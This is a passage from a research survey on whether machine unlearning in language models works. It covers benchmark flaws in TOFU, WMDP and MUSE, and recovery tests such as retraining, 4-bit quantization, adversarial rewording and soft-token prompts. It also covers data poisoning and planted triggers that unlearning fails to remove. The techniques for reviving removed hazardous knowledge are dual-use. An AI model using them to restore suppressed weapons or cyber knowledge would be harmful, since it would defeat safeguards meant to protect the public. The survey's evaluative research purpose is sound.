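*Are we making progress in unlearning?* describes the NeurIPS conference's unlearning competition, whose organisers scored entries by how close they came to retrained models. The 1,121 teams received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. They had to write a program that removed the influence of certain people's photographs from it in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

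The organisers ran each program 512 times and trained 512 reference models. For every photograph in the forget set, they recorded how confident each model was in the right answer. They then looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the unlearned models from the references. Let a be the share of unlearned models that the best rule mistakes for references, and b the share of references it mistakes for unlearned models. The estimated ε for that photograph is the larger of

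ln((1 − δ − a) ÷ b) and ln((1 − δ − b) ÷ a)

If the rule does no better than a coin toss, a and b are both 0.5 and ε is about 0. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the two values are 1.5 and 2.1, so ε is 2.1. The points a photograph earned halved with each 0.5 rise in ε. The final score was the average number of points, multiplied by the model's accuracy relative to the references on the retain set and on new photographs. This estimate can show that unlearning failed, but it cannot prove an upper bound on ε, because a better rule might give a larger value.

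After the competition, the organisers compared seven leading entries with existing methods, using twice as many models as in the competition. Several entries beat the existing methods, which the organisers called substantial progress on their measure. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights and received the largest penalty for poor accuracy. On a second dataset, with little or no retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat the existing methods.

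The organisers cautioned that this was not necessarily a fair comparison, because entrants had spent months improving this particular score, while the inventors of the older methods may have had other measures in mind. Earlier work most often measured the difference in average accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned model and the reference, but the organisers found that methods with similar differences could have very different forgetting scores. They also warned that checking a method this way can take far more computing than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Maini and colleagues had considered the same approach for TOFU and rejected it because retraining hundreds of language models is impractical.

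### Averages that hide individuals

The organisers estimated ε for each photograph because two methods can have a similar overall ε and treat individual photographs very differently. Most unlearning papers, however, had used a membership test that applies one rule to every example. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues built a separate test for each example, based on how models behave on it when they have been trained on it and when they have not. These tests were much stronger for both image and language models, and showed that the usual ones had overestimated privacy.

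If 100 people ask for deletion, and a test does no better than guessing on 95 of them but is always right about the other five, its average accuracy is 52.5%. That looks like near-perfect protection, even though those five people have no protection against the test. Hayes and colleagues found that some methods reduced the risk for some forgotten examples while raising it for others, and could also leave people in the retain set less protected. MUSE's membership score is an average over the whole forget set, so it can hide the same problem.

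### Small changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, changed benchmark questions in ways an ordinary user might. In one TOFU example, they combined a question about a forgotten author and a question about a retained author in a single prompt. The reference model, retrained without the forgotten data, guessed wrongly on the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to say it didn't know refused both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material, answered both correctly.

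Over the whole set, both methods did well on the retained questions when these were asked alone, but much worse when they came in pairs. Gradient ascent scored lower than both methods on the single questions but about the same on the pairs. A researcher using the paired questions could therefore reach a different conclusion about which method does the least damage.

On WMDP, Thaker and colleagues took the questions that test what a model should keep and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used for unlearning. The original Zephyr-7B model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy over all subjects fell by 28 points, close to the level of guessing. In Li and colleagues' results, RMU had lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the same subjects by only one point.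 RMU disrupts a model's activations whenever hazardous material appears, so a single word was enough to disrupt its answer to an unrelated question.

Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can score well without removing any knowledge from the model. They filtered a model's replies to TOFU questions, returning a refusal whenever a forgotten author's full name appeared. The filter handled every question correctly on the two smaller tasks and 99.7% of the forget questions on the largest, where it missed one that gave only a surname. A fixed refusal would not match the retrained reference, but many papers that use TOFU don't make that comparison.

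ECO's good results on WMDP had a similar explanation. The testing software adds a line to each question naming its subject, and the names of the subjects to retain often contained the word "college". ECO's classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, the classifier sorted only 37% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing.

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran methods including NPO and RMU on small parts of the forget sets in MUSE and WMDP. As little as 5%, chosen at random, gave about the same scores as the full set. They attribute most of the effect to a small number of keywords. For WMDP this is partly good news, because Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove a field of knowledge using only a sample of texts. For a publisher who wants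 particular articles removed, it is a serious flaw in the test, because a developer could leave out 95% of the text and still get about the same score.

### How the answer is scored

Word-overlap scores can fall sharply even when the model still reveals the private fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a TOFU author who writes in English. After unlearning, the reply's overlap with the true answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the true answer's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.06. But the reply still contained "English", the only private fact in the answer.

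Many tests also take only one reply to each question, usually by choosing the most likely token at every step. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, sampled many replies instead and found that single-reply tests had wrongly indicated successful unlearning. Suppose a model gives the woman's address in 2% of its replies. A test of the most likely reply would miss it, but someone who asked 100 times would have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. The language of the question matters too, because unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

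Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Some researchers briefly train an unlearned model, or search for a prompt that restores its answers, and treat the recovered answers as proof that the model still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues asked whether the training or the prompt might have supplied the answers.

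Researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each invented author in the TOFU benchmark and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the facts they tested. The invented authors evidently have enough in common for a model to learn what a right answer tends to look like. A model that has forgotten some authors could therefore improve on questions about them after training on others.

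Feng and colleagues' argument about prompts is less convincing. An earlier study had found a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that this many correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits of information and that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500, so the prompt could in principle contain the answers. But the search for the prompt had used fewer than ten of the roughly 1,300 questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded the answers to the rest. One possible explanation is that the search also used the original model, which still had the knowledge.

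They also trained a small Llama model on the test questions, used it to find a prompt, and gave that prompt to an ordinary copy of the model. The copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is consistent with the prompt passing answers from the trained model to the copy, though a good prompt may also help a model use knowledge it already has.

The answer format can change both a model's score and how two unlearning methods compare. When Feng and colleagues scored a restored model by which of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability, it got 53.9% of the biology questions right. When it had to write out an answer, it got 26.3%. They also measured how easily a prompt could draw out the right answer to 100 questions on each WMDP subject. With multiple-choice letters, both RMU and NPO made this slightly harder than in the original model. With written answers, RMU made it harder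 on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to make it easier.

Dorna and colleagues used their OpenUnlearning framework to test measures of forgetting. They trained some models on the facts to be forgotten and others without them, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. They also checked whether the scores stayed reliable after further training or after storing the weights at lower precision. These checks can identify measures that fail to detect retained knowledge, but they cannot show that a model has forgotten something.

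### What the word should mean

Yoon and colleagues think part of the confusion comes from the word "unlearning". They want to reserve it for methods that start from a precisely listed forget set and aim to produce a model close to the retrained reference. They would name other methods for what they do, such as suppression, editing or refusal. In their view the word implies a guarantee, and researchers often promise deletion in a paper's introduction but then report only that the model stopped answering. They name recent papers that use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained reference, so the test measures only whether the model stops answering.

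The best example from Yoon and colleagues is a company that trains a model on another firm's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to answer those problems but keeps the skill it gained from them, it will pass most benchmarks. A model retrained without the solutions would lack whatever part of the skill came from them. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend testing for such skills with new problems and comparing the results with those of the retrained model.

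Developers worried about weapons can reasonably reply that they need the knowledge gone, whatever the process is called. For them, closeness to a retrained model can be the wrong target. If the retrained model can still derive a dangerous procedure from textbooks in the retain set, matching it perfectly would leave the danger in place. Li and colleagues argue for unlearning on the grounds that a model without the knowledge stays safe even when someone tricks it into cooperating. They suggest offering the full model only to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers.

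Yoon and colleagues agree that these goals are worthwhile and say they object only to the shared name and the evidence that goes with it. They would accept "unlearning" as a general term if qualifiers such as "data unlearning" came with fixed standards of proof. A change of name would not solve the harder problem that people who use unlearning for safety have no agreed reference. Triantafillou and colleagues' second reference, a model trained without any example of the concept, is the closest to what they need, but nobody has built one for a subject as broad as virology.

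### Why the reported gains do not add up

Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% used separate sets of questions for what to forget and what to keep. Almost half used one of five popular benchmarks, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed" for language models. Even with a shared benchmark, researchers choose their own models, task sizes, settings and measures, and Shankar and colleagues conclude that direct comparison between studies is still difficult.

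This freedom makes it easy to find an improvement. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, so that it has an even chance of winning on any given measure. If a researcher tries five unrelated measures, the new method has a 97% chance of winning on at least one. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also vary the model, the task and the settings. Even without cheating, a group that believes in one measure will tune its method to it, and the next group may do the same with another. Results can differ widely between measures. When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of their comparison, the ranking nearly reversed.

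In January 2024, none of Maini and colleagues' methods scored above 0.01 on forget quality when removing two authors from Llama 2. By June, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the same task. The task has only 40 questions, so the score is weak evidence that the problem is solved. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged and subtracts a second model's scores while the model runs, so anyone with the original weights still has the model's knowledge of the authors. A year later, in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' study of where knowledge is stored, no method came close to 0.05 when removing 20 authors from newer models while keeping most of their utility.

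WMDP has a different problem: its scores have little room left to improve. RMU had already brought Zephyr's score on hazardous biology down to 31.2% in 2024, and guessing gives 25%. With about 1,300 questions, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.2 points, so small improvements on RMU mean very little, though papers still report them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), published in November, presents a method that scores lower than RMU on hazardous biology and cybersecurity and slightly higher on MMLU, using Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B. These scores don't show whether changing a single answer option would disrupt the new method as badly as it disrupted RMU.

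## Tests of whether the information is still there

A model that no longer gives a woman's address may have lost it, or may only have stopped producing it. To find out which, researchers train the model a little more, change how the computer stores its weights, or reword the question. If the address returns with less help than a model that never had it would need, the weights still held it.

One test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on the woman's page and count the steps it needs before it can complete her address. Any model can learn the address this way, so the count must be compared with that of a reference model retrained without the page. If the unlearned model needs ten steps and the reference needs 40, the unlearned model's head start must have come from information still in its weights. Another test is to fine-tune the unlearned model on other people's forgotten addresses and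 then ask for hers. If it answers correctly, it must have retained her address, because a model that never saw her page could not work out her house number from strangers' addresses.

A recovery test can show that information survived, but if it finds nothing, the information may still be there for a better test to find.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided a set of facts at random into five groups of 157 and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the unlearned model on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth, so the retraining never showed the model the answers it was tested on. If unlearning had mainly taught the model to avoid answering questions of this kind, retraining it to answer the 628 should also lead it to answer the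 other 157.

The test works only if nobody could infer the fifth group of facts from the other four. Otherwise the retraining might teach the model the answers, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU. Dates are safer, because learning when the World Health Organization began its work does not help a model date an unrelated event.

Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, treated as random, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is fully removed if

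I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps in guessing another. If the organisation had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should have come out no differently, apart from the usual randomness of training. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

Three of the four question sets covered material models learn in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP, with overlapping questions removed. The fourth covered random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed just by suppressing one wording.

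They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The main results include only versions that lost at most 5% of the original accuracy on retained questions. The measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. For the invented birthdays, it was still high with RMU but under 35% with the other two methods.

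The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a model that scored 25% by guessing would have a recovery rate of 31%. To measure this baseline for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned them, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model that knew none of them would get. In those two cases, the test found little left to recover.

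The results for pretrained facts matter more for most real requests. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on fine-tuned facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more reliable than it is. But Deeb and Roger used only one set of fine-tuned facts, and RMU did badly on that set too.

The researchers had no model that had never learned the pretrained facts, since making one would mean repeating the pretraining without them. For the dates of events, the 88% recovery rate is hard to explain unless the information was still in the weights. The evidence is a little weaker for MMLU and WMDP, where a model can use general knowledge to rule out some of the options.

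The need to preserve utility does not explain why unlearning failed to remove the information. When the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. Retraining also often restored the forgotten facts when unlearning used no retain loss, the training term meant to preserve the model's other knowledge.

To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model that they knew contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so unlearning didn't change the weights that had learned the birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped from 98% to 35%, while the model still got 82% of the other birthdays right. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought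 accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

The test could still miss facts if a method had hidden each one in a different part of the model, because exposing some might not expose the others. It also cannot measure the removal of a skill such as programming, which is hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained models on the forgotten text. They call forgetting reversible if retraining brings accuracy on that text nearly back to its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on retained text. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

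In one experiment, researchers sent Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 unlearning requests in a row, using scientific abstracts and computer code. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on all the text it was supposed to have forgotten. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
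| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |

The model trained on random labels could predict almost nothing after unlearning, but brief fine-tuning restored its ability to predict. Only the larger learning rate did lasting damage, and combining it with gradient ascent destroyed the model.

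The recovery on the forget set is hard to interpret because the fine-tuning used the same text. Several models were more accurate on it afterward than the original model, so they must have gained something from the fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had strengthened features connected with the forgotten text. A simpler explanation is that the models learned the text again during fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compared the results with the original model but not with one that had never been trained on the text, so it is unclear how much of the 80% came from information already in the weights before fine-tuning.

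The recovery on the retain set is better evidence, since the fine-tuning did not include that text. A model that had lost the ability to predict abstracts and code could hardly have relearned it so quickly. But this shows only that the model's general abilities survived, not that particular forgotten passages did.

Before any retraining, Xu and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that the unlearning could be reversed. They reduced the activations at each layer to two numbers and measured how far these had moved from their original values, averaged over the layers. On the forget set, the distance after gradient ascent was about 10 at the lowest learning rate, 12 at the middle one and 133 at the highest. Only the model with the largest distance failed to recover when retrained. Ordinary test scores would not have distinguished it from the other two, because accuracy had collapsed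 in all three cases.

One case looked close to the ideal. Gradient difference, applied only to weights chosen by WAGLE, cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 37.8%. Fine-tuning on part of the retain set brought it back only to 46.9%. With a higher learning rate, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%.

They call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to include "seemingly". The fine-tuning in these two tests included none of the forgotten text, whereas in their main experiments as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The forgetting may have lasted because the tests were easier. The unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points, a large drop for a method meant to leave other knowledge intact.

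### Rounding the weights

Forgotten material can return without any training when a model is quantized, meaning that its weights are stored with fewer bits. People often do this so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14, small enough for many laptops.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested what this does to unlearned models. In the simplest kind of quantization, the computer replaces each weight w in a block by

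Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = largest absolute weight in the block ÷ 2^(N − 1)

N is the number of bits and Δ is the distance between neighbouring values that the computer can store. If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning raised a weight from 30 to 33. Rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 25, which erases the change. Rounding to 8 bits gives about 29.7 and 32.8, which preserves most of it. A weight close to a rounding boundary would still round to a different value after unlearning, even with 4 bits. But if weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 crosses one only 12% of the time (3/25).

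Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage the model. MUSE uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate 30 times higher. Many weights therefore round to the same values in the unlearned model as in the original, and the rounded original still contains the material meant to be forgotten.

The results on MUSE's news articles fit this explanation. The scores are for answers to questions, and higher means more knowledge.

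| Model | Forgotten text, full precision | Forgotten text, 4 bits | Retained text, full precision | Retained text, 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
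| NPO with retain loss | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

Rounding barely changed the retrained reference's score on forgotten text, but it raised gradient difference's score from below the reference's to well above it. The extra knowledge must therefore have still been in the unlearned model's weights. Rounding also reversed much of the damage to performance on retained text. After rounding, the four methods that tried to preserve utility scored close to the rounded original model on both forgotten and retained text.

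Plain gradient ascent seems to pass only because it had destroyed the model, and rounding could not restore it.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across these four methods and two sets of text, the unlearned models at full precision retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Even a model that never saw the text can score above zero on this scale. On the news questions, the retrained reference scored 52% of what the original did, so the 21% average includes some cases of forgetting too much.

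In one of the clearest examples, a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books by gradient ascent with a KL penalty scored 13.0 for copying their text, slightly below the retrained reference's 14.3. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the model's score to 75.6, while the reference's fell to 13.6. Rounding to 8 bits mostly left scores close to their full-precision values. On the news articles, two more sophisticated ways of rounding to 4 bits gave nearly the same results as the simple one.

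This matters more than most attacks for a company that publishes its model's weights. A user who rounds the weights to run the model at home might restore the forgotten material by accident.

### Poisoned training data

Evaluators can also test whether unlearning removes the influence of data that teaches the model no facts. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that make a model behave badly. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), these attacks are easy to carry out and hard to detect. If the developer finds the planted examples and unlearns them, the bad behaviour should disappear, as it would in a model retrained without them.

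In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024, revised 2026), Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods often fail to remove the effects of poisoned training data from image classifiers and language models. Some of the attacks they tested lowered accuracy in general, and others caused mistakes on chosen inputs. The methods failed across these types of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget.

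They also invented a test called Gaussian poisoning, which adds faint random noise to some of the training examples. The noise contains no fact that anyone could ask about and isn't meant to make the model misbehave. After unlearning, the researchers check whether the model is still unusually sensitive to changes in the direction of that noise. Their score averages zero for noise that wasn't used in training, so they don't have to train a second model without the noise for comparison.

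Such a test suits the woman's request, which is to remove a page's influence. A model could refuse every question about her and still fail the test. The result is less useful to a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, because a model may keep a statistical trace of a document without being able to use its contents.

*MUBox* (2025) reports that the success of unlearning poisoned examples varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs, and the developer already knew which examples were poisoned. In some tests the attacker had changed the labels, and in others had added to the photographs a small pattern that triggered a chosen wrong answer. One method could no longer maintain the model's accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled photographs rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

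Shankar and colleagues consider planted triggers the harmful associations that gradient-based unlearning is least able to remove. They also point out that the attacker already knows the trigger. The attacker therefore needs only one question to use it, while a developer may test a thousand without finding it.

### Asking in a different way

The tests on poisoned data require control over the training data, and the relearning tests require access to the weights. Most people can only send a model questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much an unlearned model reveals through questions alone. The team came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research publicised the work in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

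Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 invented authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods work through the prompt and leave the model's own weights unchanged. These two had poor forget quality even with only two authors to forget (0.27 and 0.41), and it fell to 0.006 or less with 20. The researchers therefore ran the recovery test only on the other four methods, which change the weights.

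That test covered two forgotten authors, with 40 questions asked in eight adversarial styles. A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies counted as recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
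| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

On these figures, unlearning prevented very few recoveries. SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality but still failed about three-quarters of the time. The failure rate ranged from 45% to 95% depending on the method and the style of the question, so a test using only one style could have been badly misleading.

The judge is the weakest part of the study. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. The researcher found no leak in four replies, but the judge had counted two of those as recoveries. In one of the two, the model had made up occupations for an author's parents, and the judge scored this false answer 0.739. Ten replies chosen to cover a range of cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but mistakes like these would also lead the judge to count recoveries from a model that had never been trained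 on information about the authors.

Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's most prominent example, a model unlearned with SimNPO answered that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name alone. Other answers are much harder to explain as guesses. A model unlearned with NPO reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. That sentence must have come from the training data, whatever the correct overall rate is.

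Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, without the adversarial wording. They scored the replies by word overlap instead of using the judge, and only 33 of 1,116 (about 3%) counted as leaks. The rate was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, where that measure may miss a correct answer written in another script. The whole study used one small model, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones or to real people.

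Two other studies from 2026 found remaining information without using adversarial questions. *Leak@k* reports that almost all existing methods leak sensitive information when a model picks its words at random in the ordinary way, which supports Scholten and colleagues' finding about sampled replies. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes a study that Anthropic published in November on 23 models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. Some scored close to chance on WMDP's lettered questions. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the options. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

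### When the test supplies the answer

A powerful enough test can make a model produce something it never learned. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for soft token attacks, which several researchers had used as evidence that unlearning had failed. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. In a soft token, a computer has adjusted those numbers directly until the model gives the desired output, and the result need not correspond to any real word.

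Chen and colleagues counted how many soft tokens it took to get the correct answers to TOFU questions from different versions of two models.

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The answers were as easy to get from the unlearned models as they had been before unlearning, but they were just as easy to get from the model that had never learned them. A researcher who tested only the unlearned models would have missed this and concluded that all seven methods had failed.

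They then used soft tokens to make a model produce random strings of characters, which could not have been in its training data. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain about 980 bits of information. A single soft token for a typical 7-billion-weight model consists of 4,096 numbers, or over 65,000 bits at two bytes each, so the soft token itself has plenty of room for the answer.

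The test gives the same result whether or not the seven methods worked, so it cannot show that they did. In the same experiments, the published model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter revealed all the unlearned information when the researchers reworded the questions by hand. Unlike the test, an ordinary question that does not contain the answer cannot supply it to the model.

Every recovery result needs a control model that never learned the material and gets exactly the same help, but only some of the studies have one.

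| Finding | Could the test supply the answer? | Control that never learned the material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deeb and Roger, facts from pretraining | unlikely, if the facts are independent | no |
| Deeb and Roger, invented birthdays | no | yes, at most 31.2% accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues, retraining on the forget set | yes | no, compared with the original model |
| Zhang and colleagues, rounding | no | yes, the retrained reference after rounding |
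| Pawelczyk and colleagues, Gaussian poisoning | no | yes, the known score for unused noise |
| Gupta and colleagues, adversarial questions | unlikely, but the judge can accept wrong answers | no |
| Chen and colleagues, soft tokens | yes | yes, and it recovered the answers too |

The rounding result is the strongest evidence that language models keep what they seem to have forgotten, because it has a control and gives the model no new information. Deeb and Roger's result for pretrained facts lacks a control but is hard to explain any other way. Xu and colleagues' figures for the forget set are much weaker evidence.

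Gupta and colleagues could easily have added a control by asking the original Llama 3.2 model the same questions before training it on TOFU's invented authors. This control would have been imperfect, because Llama 3.2 came out months after TOFU appeared online and its training data may already have included those authors. Llama 2, which came out before TOFU, would have been a safer choice.

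## Why forgotten material returns, and methods built to prevent it

Researchers have several explanations for why forgotten material often stays in a model's weights, some of which have led to methods that make forgetting last longer. The explanations are provisional, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

### Different weights can give the same answers

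Most unlearning methods train on a model's outputs, but very different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model's score for "Elm" is a + b, where a = 3 encodes the woman's address and b = 0 is mainly used for other tasks. The developer wants a score of 0 and uses (a + b)² as the forget loss, which is zero whenever b = −a. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount and stops at a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, the closest solution to the starting point. Half the address is still in a, and b cancels it. Complete removal would mean a = 0 and b = 0, which is farther away and has the same loss.

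Real models seem to have many such solutions. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) looked for paths between models that had unlearned the same MUSE text with different random seeds. The scores for forgotten and retained text stayed steady along a curve joining the models' weights, which suggests the solutions form one connected region. The scores cannot show which models in that region have actually lost the text.

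Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model would lose its knowledge if its outputs matched those of the retrained reference almost perfectly. They trained a 100-million-weight model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were almost identical to the reference's. When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference learned it.

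They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the reference's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The two copies had the same targets and differed only in their starting weights, so the bilingual model must have relearned Korean faster because of what its weights already held. The result was the same when the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

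This is the clearest evidence that forgetting is shallow because of how the weights change, so better targets would not be enough. Datamodel matching, for example, tries to predict the reference model's outputs, then fine-tunes the old model to match them. Even if the predictions were perfect, the fine-tuning could leave the knowledge in place.

### Forgotten and retained knowledge share weights

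In the example above, b also affects other outputs, and unlearning has moved it from 0 to −1.5. Further training on retained text may push it back towards 0. The score for "Elm" would then rise to 1.5, although nobody has shown the model the address again.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found this kind of recovery in small image classifiers. They removed 500 photographs of aeroplanes from a model trained on CIFAR-10, choosing unusual ones because a retrained model would recognise typical ones anyway. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the removed photographs fell to around 50%, about the same as in the retrained reference model. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on the retain set alone, accuracy on the removed photographs rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed just below 50% in the reference.

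The reference had the same extra training, so the retained photographs could not have taught the models to recognise the removed ones. Photographs the model had never trained on also brought back the old answers, but less strongly. This suggests some of the recovery comes from restoring the particular weights that the original training set.

Sharing also makes it hard to remove just one fact learned from a longer text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models with 2 to 8 billion weights on invented biographies. Some training texts combined several facts, such as a man's birthplace, job and children. Removing one of these facts while keeping the others from the same text was much harder than removing everything in the text. If the woman's page also describes her published research, making a model forget only her address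 may therefore be harder than making it forget the whole page.

### Frequent facts and the way a model learned them

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in training are harder to remove. They trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people, showing one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest. They then used questions and answers to unlearn facts from either the frequent group or an infrequent one.

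In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography, it completed the employer's name about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group. A test that used only questions would have missed this difference. In larger models, the rate of completing biographies correctly exceeded the accuracy on questions by a wider margin.

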